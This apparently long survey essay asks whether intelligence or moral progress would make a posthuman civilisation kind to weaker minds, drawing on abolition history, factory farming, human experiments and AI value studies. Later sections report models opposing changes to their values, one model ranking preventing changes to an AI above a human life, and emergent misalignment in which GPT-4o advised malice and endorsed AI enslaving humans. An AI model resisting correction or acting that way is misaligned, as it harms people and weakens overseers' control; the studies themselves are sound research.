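A purely economic explanation of abolition is hard to reconcile with the Dutch case. The Netherlands had wage labour and one of the world's richest market economies long before Britain industrialised, but it never had a large popular movement against slavery, and it kept slavery in Suriname until 1863. An economic alternative to slavery may have been necessary for abolition, but it wasn't sufficient.

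Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British antislavery movement owed a lot to political accident. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. During the American Revolution, each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way for Britons to show their nation's virtue. Without the war, a movement might have started much later, and the most powerful navy in the world might not have enforced its aims.

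It's harder to say whether slavery would still be legal if the British movement had failed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each forced millions of people to work, so slavery is compatible with modern industry. A realist can point out that both systems collapsed, but Germany's collapsed when it lost a war, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that modern values might be much more authoritarian if it had won.

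Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. In 1791 they rose in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and in 1804, after defeating Napoleon's army, they founded Haiti. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the British Empire. During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands fled the plantations, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. W. E. B. Du Bois described the flight from the plantations as a general strike in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935). The historian João Pedro Marques doubts that revolts were decisive. He argues that people had rebelled against slavery for centuries, and that outside Haiti it ended only where there was also an abolitionist movement. His critics reply that even there, revolts helped persuade governments that slavery was too dangerous to keep.

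If slavery was abolished largely because enslaved people resisted, abolition is weaker evidence about how the strong will treat those who can't resist. Enslaved people could burn plantations or run away, and those who gained their freedom could write books, as Olaudah Equiano did in 1789.

The British petitioners are better evidence. In 1792 about 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, many of them in Manchester, where mills spun slave-grown cotton. They had nothing to fear from anyone enslaved in Jamaica, yet they asked Parliament to give up a profitable trade for the sake of strangers. Parliament eventually did. When it later freed the slaves, it paid £20 million in compensation, all of it to their owners.

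Judicial torture may also have ended partly for legal rather than moral reasons. John Langbein argues in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977) that courts tortured suspects because the law required either a confession or two eyewitnesses to convict anyone of a serious crime. Once judges could punish people on weaker evidence, they needed fewer confessions, and this change began before Enlightenment writers such as Voltaire made torture a scandal. Governments later went back to torture for other purposes. According to Darius Rejali's *Torture and Democracy* (2007), democracies favoured methods that leave no marks because journalists and human rights monitors were watching. This secrecy suggests that public values had changed, but the change did little to protect prisoners.

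### Animals that cannot campaign

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that women, enslaved people and other oppressed groups helped win their rights by persuading, protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't do this, and digital minds might not either, since their designers could make them never complain. So even if past progress had a reliable cause, that cause may not help the weaker minds a posthuman civilisation would be most likely to create.

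The treatment of farm animals is the clearest existing test of how a technically advanced society treats weaker minds. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. Since then, people have learned far more about how animals feel and behave, and many countries now punish anyone who torments a dog. But factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now supplies most of the world's meat.

Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to show that the annual number has risen continuously for 60 years, reaching 83 billion in 2022. This excludes the male chicks that the egg industry kills soon after they hatch. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which also uses FAO data, gives more than 85.4 billion for 2023, or over ten animals for every living person.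 That was 1.79% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.88%. At 1.79% a year, the number slaughtered would double in about 39 years. People also kill hundreds of millions of fish every day, according to Our World in Data, although nobody knows the number at all precisely.

Killing an animal is different from making it suffer, so how the animals live matters more here than how many are killed. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, according to Green Queen. Breeders have made meat chickens grow so fast that many have trouble walking, and farmers in many countries keep pregnant sows in crates too narrow to turn round in.

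The law often protects these practices. Many American states exempt customary farming methods from their cruelty laws. This in effect lets farmers decide which suffering counts as justified, because a painful method becomes safer from prosecution as more of them adopt it.

Optimists can reply that attitudes have changed faster than behaviour. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 47% of American adults said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, although nearly all Americans eat meat. The European Union banned the smallest and barest cages for hens from 2012. Perhaps people will give up factory farming once they can buy equally good meat grown from cells, but this meat won't help animals if a society forbids it to protect its farmers. Italy banned its sale in 2023 and Florida did so in 2024, before it was cheap enough to compete.

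### Security, wealth and a wider circle

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) how moral concern can expand in some places and shrink in others. They call a morality inclusive if it gives proper standing to outsiders, even those who can neither help nor threaten anyone. In their view, evolution gave humans a morality that adjusts to their surroundings. Where strangers are likely to bring disease, violence or competition for food, people develop a narrow and suspicious morality. Where people are safe and prosperous, and have institutions that let strangers cooperate, they can develop an inclusive one. Buchanan and Powell therefore compare inclusive morality to a luxury good. It is also easy to lose, since a demagogue can make people feel threatened when they are safe.

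Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy's long-term, but fragile appeal* reports the survey researchers' view that people everywhere want free choice, but those who grow up unsure of surviving put security first.

Huemer rejects a simpler theory of this kind, that genes make people liberal when they are rich and secure. He observes that aristocrats were the richest and most secure people of their time, yet oppressed everybody else. This is a fair objection to the idea that wealth alone makes people kind. It is weaker against Buchanan and Powell's theory, which also requires peaceful institutions, because many aristocrats lived in fear of rival families and peasant revolts.

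The survey evidence on wealth is mixed. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer European countries had more distinctive values, but no significant link in Asia or Africa. Income per person in both Hong Kong and Canada rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 between 2000 and 2020, but their values moved further apart. Jackson and Medvedev don't claim to know whether wealth changes values.

A posthuman civilisation would certainly be wealthy, and it might also be safe from hunger and disease. Unlike slaveholders, who had reason to fear their slaves, it would have nothing to fear from the minds in its computers. But its members might still fear one another, since two posthuman powers competing for the same galaxy could feel as threatened as two tribes competing for a valley.

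Even a perfectly secure civilisation might not become kinder as a result. Buchanan and Powell describe how humans develop, and a machine with a different origin need not respond to security in the same way. A digital copy of a human brain might, if nobody had removed that response.

Wealth can also increase cruelty to beings that people don't yet care about morally. A poor family may keep six hens in a yard, while a company in a rich country keeps a hundred thousand in a shed. People generally eat more meat as they escape poverty, and most have not become concerned enough about animals to offset the increase. Posthuman wealth could have a similar effect, because it would make it easier both to care about simulated minds and to create trillions of them.

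MacAskill and Moorhouse raise another doubt about whether the causes of moral progress will last. Liberal societies may have spread because they did better economically, perhaps by letting more people learn, work and trade freely. Once machines do all the work, human labour will have no economic value, and treating people well will no longer make a society richer. They also suggest that globalisation encouraged countries to adopt similar values because shared values made trade easier and war less likely. Neither cause would give a posthuman civilisation a reason to protect minds it doesn't need.

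### What future change would show

The argument assumes that morality has improved, but we judge the past by values that the past produced. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it trivial that history has trended towards modern values. If it had trended towards other values, people would now be proud of those instead. Changes for the worse are also hard to see, because a society rarely welcomes people who defend views it has abandoned. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from total utilitarianism, which counts every additional happy life as a gain. If American women had kept having at least four children each, as they did until the late nineteenth century, the country would have over a billion people. A total utilitarian could regard today's smaller families as an enormous loss, though hardly anyone considers them a moral failure.

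Huemer replies that we can tell which beliefs are likely to be biases without first assuming that liberalism is true. Evolution and culture would lead us to expect people to favour their own group and admire conquest, not to believe that all people are equal, so he thinks the belief in equality is more likely to come from reason. But that belief may be useful to people who have to live and trade with strangers, in which case we can explain it without moral truth.

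Realists can also accept much of the economic history. A planter who lives off slavery has a strong motive not to see that it is wrong, and once he can make a living using wage labour instead, he can more easily consider the question honestly. On this view, economic change removed an obstacle to seeing the truth. But an antirealist would also expect people to condemn slavery once they no longer needed it, so the timing of abolition doesn't favour either side.

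Huemer expects every society to have moral errors that only a few of its members notice, so factory farming doesn't refute his theory. Jeremy Bentham asked in 1789 whether animals can suffer, and there are many more reformers today. But the first objections to slavery came more than two thousand years before it became illegal everywhere. A theory that allows delays that long is very hard to test, and even if it is correct, weaker minds could be treated cruelly in the meantime.

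How factory farming ends, if it ends, would be better evidence. Suppose many countries with different religions and economies, and with little influence over one another, banned it while it was still the cheapest way to produce meat. Hens can't campaign, trade or retaliate, so the usual explanations for moral change would not apply. Realists would have much stronger evidence than the abolition of slavery gives them, though antirealists could still say that people had extended their existing sympathy for animals. If instead each country gave up factory farming only when meat grown from cells became cheaper, and kept it wherever farmers had enough votes, prices and politics would explain the change without any appeal to moral truth.

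Another test would be how societies treat people after machines take over their work. If societies still respected people who could no longer strike, fight or earn, economic usefulness could not be the reason. If that respect faded as people became less useful, past moral progress would seem to have reflected what the powerful needed from everyone else.

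## Studies of intelligence, power and kindness in people

History happened only once, so it is hard to tell whether people became less cruel because they reasoned better or because something else changed at the same time. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker took up Singer's image of the escalator and attributed much of the change to better reasoning. He argued that people had become better at abstract thought. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, with large gains on the most abstract questions. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone who thinks concretely might say that dogs hunt rabbits, while someone used to abstraction says that both are mammals. Pinker suggested that people who learn to step back from their own experience in this way also get better at seeing moral questions from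 other people's point of view.

To test this, researchers would have to measure both how well people reason and how they treat others when kindness requires a sacrifice. They would also have to change people's reasoning and see whether their behaviour changed too, because people who score high on reasoning also tend to be richer and better educated. To learn much about the treatment of weaker minds, they would have to study how people treat those who can't retaliate. Few studies do more than one of these things.

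### Cooperating with someone who can hit back

Garrett Jones reported in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008) that students in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperated 5–8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score. But universities with high scores differ from others in many ways, which could also explain the result.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, grouped students by intelligence in laboratory experiments involving 792 people in all. Students took a test of reasoning about visual patterns and returned two days later to play games against others with similar scores, without knowing how they had been grouped. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 points a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that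 player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again.

At first the high and low scorers cooperated about equally often. By the end, the high scorers cooperated 80–90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%.

The high scorers don't seem to have been nicer people. When Proto and his colleagues asked players whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel good, the two groups gave similar answers. The low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 points but risked an arrangement worth 23 points a round more than mutual defection. In games where breaking a working arrangement brought no immediate gain, the two groups did about equally well. When the chance of playing again fell to 50%, both groups cooperated at similarly low rates, except in one session.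 Proto and his colleagues conclude that more intelligent people are "not unconditional cooperators".

This is good evidence that intelligence helps people see why they should cooperate with someone who can retaliate. It gives no reason to expect kindness to someone who can't, because a more intelligent player who wanted points would notice sooner that defecting was safe.

In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, the earnings of both groups rose and ended up close together, so the high scorers don't seem to have exploited the others. But they didn't know which players had scored lower. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) showed some players their partner's approximate test score. Players who could see that their partner had scored lower were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round.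 This reduced their partners' first-round earnings by 2.27 points, while their own earnings hardly changed. They cooperated less when the gap in scores was bigger.

This looks more like distrust than cruelty, since a player who expects a partner to make mistakes has a reason to be careful. A second game is more worrying. Each player had a favourite outcome, and both earned nothing unless they settled on the same one. When the player who gave way still earned 25 points to the other's 48, higher scorers pushed for their own favourite more often if they knew that their partner had scored lower. When giving way earned only 12 points, they didn't push more often. Lambrecht and colleagues conjecture that they held back because they expected more resistance from partners with more to lose.

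Only 100 of the 430 players in this study played the prisoner's dilemma, and all of them could retaliate. The gap between two German university students is also tiny compared with the gap between a human and a superintelligence.

### Kindness to those who cannot refuse

Economists can study how the power to retaliate affects generosity by comparing two games. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the other person has to accept. Proposers in the ultimatum game offer about 40% of the money on average. Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred experiments in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011) and found that dictators give about 28% on average and that 36% give nothing.

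People are less generous to someone powerless, but most still give something in the dictator game. That may make them look kinder than they are, because the worst they can do is give nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List let some dictators take money from the other person as well as give it, and far fewer of them gave anything. A posthuman can always take from a simulated peasant too, so List's version is the closer comparison.

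It is not clear whether more intelligent people give more in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another. In *Too Smart to Be Selfish?* (2013), Chia-Ching Chen and colleagues found that students with higher scores on the SAT maths section gave more, but students with higher grades gave less.

Dictators may also be generous because they can easily imagine being in the other person's place. Diet is a harder test of kindness, since people don't expect to be in a farm animal's place. In *IQ in Childhood and Vegetarianism in Adulthood* (2007), Catharine Gale and colleagues followed 8,170 British people who had taken an intelligence test at the age of ten. By the age of thirty, 4.5% called themselves vegetarian, although a third of those said they ate fish or chicken. With sex, social class and qualifications taken into account, each extra 15 points of childhood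 IQ (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of being vegetarian by 1.2, which would raise 4.5% to about 5.3%. Some of these people probably gave up meat for their health, so the effect of intelligence on concern for animals may be smaller still.

Research on prejudice also gives Pinker partial support. *Answering Unresolved Questions About the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2016) used a representative sample of 5,914 Americans. People with lower cognitive ability were more prejudiced against groups that seemed unconventional or whose members had little choice about belonging. People with higher ability were more prejudiced against groups that seemed conservative or whose members had chosen to join. This is mildly encouraging if prejudice is worse when its targets can't help being what they are, but less so if intelligence mostly changes whom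 people dislike.

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues ran two studies with a total of 622 participants. They asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save when they couldn't save everyone. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs rather than one person. Almost all the adults would save one person rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. These results are close to the opposite of what we might expect if better reasoning widened moral concern by itself, since adults would then care more about animals than young children do.

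The adults may be right about whom to save, and children know less about what people's lives contain. The adults' answers also don't make them cruel, since someone can rescue a person before a hundred pigs and still object to keeping the pigs in crates. But Wilks and her co-authors think that people probably learn from their society to rank humans so far above animals. If so, members of a posthuman society might learn to rank themselves just as far above us.

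### Whether thinking about ethics helps

Perhaps general intelligence matters less than thinking hard about morality, which ethics professors do for a living. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed professors at selected universities in five American states. The 58% who replied were 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments.

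The answers about eating the meat of mammals were as follows:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated eating it regularly as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average meals containing it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to think that eating meat was bad, but only 8 points less likely to eat it at dinner, a difference that was barely significant. Ethicists did not behave significantly better than both of the other groups on any of the eight issues in the survey, which also included charity, voting and answering students' emails.

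Schwitzgebel and Rust discuss several ways in which reflection might relate to behaviour. People might discover moral truths by reflecting, and then act on them. They might discover the truths without changing their behaviour, as externalists about motivation would allow. Or they might use reflection to find excuses for what they were going to do anyway. The meat figures don't fit any of these neatly. Ethicists who thought eating meat was bad were about half as likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal as those who didn't (27% against 52%), so their opinions were related to what they ate. But we can't tell from the survey whether the opinion changed the diet, or whether people who didn't much like meat found it easier to condemn.

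The true differences may be smaller than the table suggests, because people overstate their own good behaviour. Of those who said they ate mammal meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal. If their answers were accurate, the figure would be at most one in seven, or about 14%. The researchers also sent the professors three emails that seemed to come from students. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had certainly received all three, only 31% answered them all.

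A later survey in German-speaking countries had similar results, except that ethicists there were more likely than other professors to be vegetarian. Meat may be an unusual case because the arguments against eating it are well known and people can act on them at every meal.

A randomised trial is better evidence of whether moral arguments can change behaviour. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. The students read an article and discussed the topic in a group for 50 minutes, and could also watch a video. The researchers used 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants to see what 495 of the students bought before and after. Among students who studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of purchases of at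 least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% among the others.

An ordinary class changed how people treated animals that could do nothing for them in return. Of all these studies, this result is the most hopeful for someone who expects understanding to reduce cruelty. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the argument, the video or the other students had made the difference. The video of a factory farm may have worked by arousing sympathy that students already had, in which case it wouldn't affect a mind without sympathy. The change was also modest. After the class, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals was unethical, compared with 29% of the others, and nearly half of the first group's purchases still contained meat.

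### What power does to people

A superintelligence would have power over weaker minds, and many people believe that power corrupts. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested this with real money in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). Leaders in their experiments decided how much to pay themselves and their followers, and could increase their own pay by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders did this more when they had more followers and when they had more options. In the second, with 240 people, honest leaders behaved better than others at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effects of power.

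The evidence that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view is weaker. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to remember having power over someone and then to draw a letter E on their foreheads. These people were more likely than others to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. In *Many Labs 3* (2016), Charles Ebersole and colleagues retested a related effect from Galinsky's paper with more than 3,000 people at 20 universities and online, and found no sign of it. However, remembering having power may not affect people in the same way as actually having it.

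Wealth gives people a milder kind of power, and it doesn't seem to make them selfish. Junhui Wu and colleagues combined hundreds of studies in *Social Class and Prosociality* (2025) and found that people of higher social class were slightly more helpful and generous on average. The link was very weak, though, and giving is a smaller sacrifice for the rich.

All of these people remained answerable to somebody. Bendahan's leaders lost their power when the experiment ended, and they lived under the same laws as their followers. No experiment has given anyone permanent, unlimited power over another being, and no ethics committee would allow it. If even a little temporary power makes people take more for themselves, unlimited power might make them behave much worse, but we can't tell from these results.

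### Minds outside the human range

Suppose the link between IQ and vegetarianism in Gale's study held at any level of intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above average, would have 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times the average odds of being vegetarian, but the chance would still be less than a quarter. The link is real but far too weak to produce a near-universal ethics, even if it extended that far.

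There is little reason to think that any link between intelligence and kindness in people would also hold in a superintelligent civilisation. Nearly everyone in these studies had parents or other carers, felt pain, learned a moral code as a child and depended on other people. Intelligence might make such a person kinder by helping them apply a concern for others they already have. Intelligence likewise helped the players in Proto's study because they wanted points. A machine with no concern for others would have none to apply, and studies of people can't show how it would behave, because almost none of the people in them lacked that concern.

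Human results are more useful for predicting the behaviour of minds that resemble ours, such as digital copies of human brains. But even these copies might be completely safe from those they mistreat, which no human has ever been. A correlation that researchers found among people who had to live with one another might therefore disappear among beings with that safety.

### Why people expect a clever machine to be kind

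Many people still infer kindness from intelligence. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett report nine experiments with 3,895 participants, most of them British. In one, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, whom experts had rated as extremely high or very low in intelligence or in morality. They expected both OmegaAI and Tom to be more moral when described as highly intelligent. In another, participants read that a technical breakthrough had given OmegaAI superhuman intelligence, or that a pill had given it to Tom. They thought both became more moral, but the increase was 0.89 points larger for OmegaAI on a seven-point scale.

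Participants might have meant only that an intelligent machine would know more about morality. So Myers and Everett told later groups to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition, and asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. Competence included knowing what people consider wrong, and motivation included wanting to avoid harm and help others. Participants expected greater intelligence to increase both, but competence more. In the last experiment, 365 people rated directly how much a leap in intelligence would change OmegaAI or Tom, and they again expected it to strengthen the wish to do good.

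In the last experiment, the people who rated OmegaAI expected the leap to make it both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so their trust was not simply naive. A machine can be both if it probably means well but could do enormous harm if it didn't.

These experiments measured people's expectations, not how machines behave. Participants knew almost nothing about the imaginary agent whose morality they rated, so they may have relied on what they knew of clever people, or assumed that anyone who built OmegaAI would try to make it good. Neither explanation is complete. Extrapolating from people does not easily explain why participants saw a stronger link in the AI. Myers and Everett suggest that people may think a person can be decent by instinct, while a machine would have to work out what is moral.

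The intuition also seems to depend on where the intelligence comes from. Myers and Everett cite research by Koverola and colleagues in which people judged humans to be less moral if they had gained superhuman mental abilities through brain technology. Someone who trusted both intuitions would have to expect superintelligent machines to be kind and superintelligent humans to be dangerous, although a posthuman civilisation might contain both.

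If philosophers and futurists also tend to infer goodness from intelligence, they will find the claim that superintelligences would converge on a kind ethics more plausible than the arguments for it justify. This wouldn't refute arguments such as Kant's or Gewirth's, which must be judged on their own steps, but it is a good reason not to count the claim's intuitive appeal as further evidence. The intuition may also not be about weaker minds. Myers and Everett asked about harm, help and fairness in general, so a participant could confidently expect OmegaAI to be good to people without having any view on how it would treat a hen or a simulated peasant.

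## What AI models show about capability and values

OmegaAI was imaginary, but researchers can put moral questions to real AI models, the only non-human systems that can answer them. Researchers can compare weak models with strong ones, or train a model on something new and ask it again. If greater capability led to kindness, more capable models should treat weaker beings better, and those from rival companies should agree more about how to treat them.

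However, the models learn from overlapping collections of human text, and their developers then train them towards values the company has chosen. If ten models condemn torture, their answers are not independent, so their agreement adds little to what we already knew about human opinion. Cruel answers are more informative, because they appear despite the developers' efforts. A model may also have no feelings or wishes, so its "values" here are only patterns in what it chooses.

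### Choosing between two worlds

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The outcomes included a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike, and the model receiving a kayak. The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

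They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would predict the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

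If a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, no set of utilities fits its preferences well. In the largest models, such cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of the triples the researchers sampled. They concluded that large models have coherent value systems.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. A model that would rather see a disease become treatable than a new museum open should also choose a complete cure over the museum. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. On average, the models chose each version at least as often as the less attractive ones in only 59.5% of cases.

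The test counted even a single small dip as a failure, and the models' choices did tend to move in the right direction. But larger models didn't reliably do better. Without time to reason, the small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed in 25%, 54% and 41% of cases. All three did better when they could reason first. A perfectly coherent model could still be extremely cruel, but until a model is coherent, it has no settled ethics that it could share with others.

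### Whether more capable models agree

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, had more similar utilities. They suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Reassuringly, more capable models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, with a few exceptions. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which would be desirable only if those values were good.

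Models also agree closely on moral dilemmas. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models made choices in 3,000 realistic dilemmas, and the correlation between any two models was at least 0.99. Their choices matched those of 47 human participants just as closely. We would expect such agreement from systems that had learned human opinion well.

Agreement on a moral verdict can also rest on different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that pairs of leading models gave the same moral verdict about 91% of the time, slightly more often than the human annotators agreed with one another (88%). But models and humans tended to give different reasons for their verdicts. If one judge forbids a cruel experiment because it hurts the subject and another because it breaks a rule, they may disagree once the rule changes.

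*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models came closer to human judgements and varied less, but the improvement was slow. With the paper's exponent of 0.10, making a model ten times larger would cut its distance from human judgements by about 21%. The paper leaves open whether larger models are approaching one shared set of values or just becoming more consistent. The study scored models against human judgements, so a model whose answers were right where most people's are wrong would have scored worse.

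Kirgis (2025) found the opposite trend in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. He used a survey based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people's moral judgements rest on several foundations, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. More capable models differed more from one another, and from a representative sample of people, in how much they relied on each foundation. So whether models converge seems to depend partly on what researchers ask them. For example, models may agree that someone should return a lost wallet but differ over how much loyalty matters in general.

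### Unequal weights on lives

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. It seemed that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also seemed to value its own well-being above a middle-class American's, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some humans. The same model might deny favouring any nationality if asked directly.

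*frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a forum post, describes how a blogger repeated the experiment on newer models. Only one, Grok 4 Fast, weighed lives roughly equally across race and sex, and the blogger believed that its developer had done this on purpose. Hardly any moral theory ranks lives by race or sex, so if these values are real, models could converge on a value without having found a moral truth.

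But the exchange rates depend heavily on the method. To calculate them, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

When the two countries' curves have the same slope a, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a).

If the gap between the two values of b is 0.5, a Japanese life is worth about 1.6 American lives when a is 1, and about 12 when a is 0.2. A model that hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a thousand can therefore seem grossly biased when it only slightly prefers one country to another.

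The results also depend on how the question is asked. When one critic rephrased it, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. When researchers in another experiment allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o consistently treated human lives as equal. A member of the original team has accepted that models don't have a single set of utilities for every context, and reported that the exchange rates move much closer to one-to-one when models reason before they answer.

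Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The models' overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But the rates at which they traded one outcome for another did change, and for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in none of them when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or had no task.

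Values that changed with the task would give a weaker mind little protection. The broad ranking is more encouraging because it puts saving lives above money in every context. But people who write about these outcomes mostly rank them the same way, so the models may have learned the ranking from human writing.

### Whether models act on the values they state

A model might choose an outcome on a questionnaire but do nothing to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models. They first confirmed that each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking. They then gave the models tasks such as writing an essay or translating a text, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. The outcome was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low.

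The models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked high. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is no different from chance. The models could have done better, because when the researchers simply urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

The model did do worse work when success would fund something harmful. The judges preferred that work to what it had done with no outcome on offer only 40.5% of the time. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so this may be a trained reluctance carrying over to the new task. That reluctance would help protect anyone the training covered.

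Humans don't always act on their stated values either, as the ethics professors showed. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the values that models reported on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices in dilemmas. The correlation for humans was 0.41, so the gap between stated values and choices is not much wider in models than in people.

### How models treat animals

Animals are a good test because they can't complain to a model or its developer. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. In one scenario, a customer asks for an authentic spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals. The model can book a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five harmless outings, such as a flamenco show. The thirteen scenarios also included elephant rides and horse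 racing, and the researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the options.

In the results from July 2026, no model avoided the harmful options more often than the 65% expected from choosing at random. The researchers then told the models that they worked for a travel company that cared about people, animals and places, but not what to book. The table shows how often five of the models avoided harmful bookings.

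| Model | Neutral company | Ethical company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | at least 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 21% | 69% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 were the oldest models in the test. Newer models from the same families booked harmful activities more often than these two when the company was neutral, but less often when it was ethical. The newer models seem to be better at working out what their employer wants. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did best of all ten models when the company was neutral, so newer models are not always worse in that setting.

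Random choice is a harsh baseline, because the researchers made a harmful option the closest match to each request. A human travel agent might book the bullfight too, and nobody has yet tested human agents on the same scenarios. The test also has only thirteen scenarios. But a model can book these trips without aiming to harm animals, as long as it serves the customer and doesn't take the animals' suffering into account. The indifferent superintelligence that Sotala and Gloor describe creates suffering workers in the same way.

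The models' concern for animals seems to follow public attention. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1%. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. Brazilek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between how often models avoided an activity and the share of public discussion of it that concerned animal welfare. Public attention doesn't determine how much an animal suffers, so if the models had reasoned from the badness of suffering, they should have treated these cases more alike.

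*Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pair of buffalo-hide boots. The models had to classify whether each statement discriminated against animals because of their species (speciesism) and whether it was morally wrong. According to Brazilek and colleagues, leading models identified speciesism but rarely judged it wrong. Like most human writers, the models could identify a moral consideration without giving it weight.

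### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions, the model gave malicious advice, claimed that AI should enslave humans or made similarly hostile remarks, which the original GPT-4o never did. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class. The code was equally bad in both cases, so the difference came from the apparent intention behind it.

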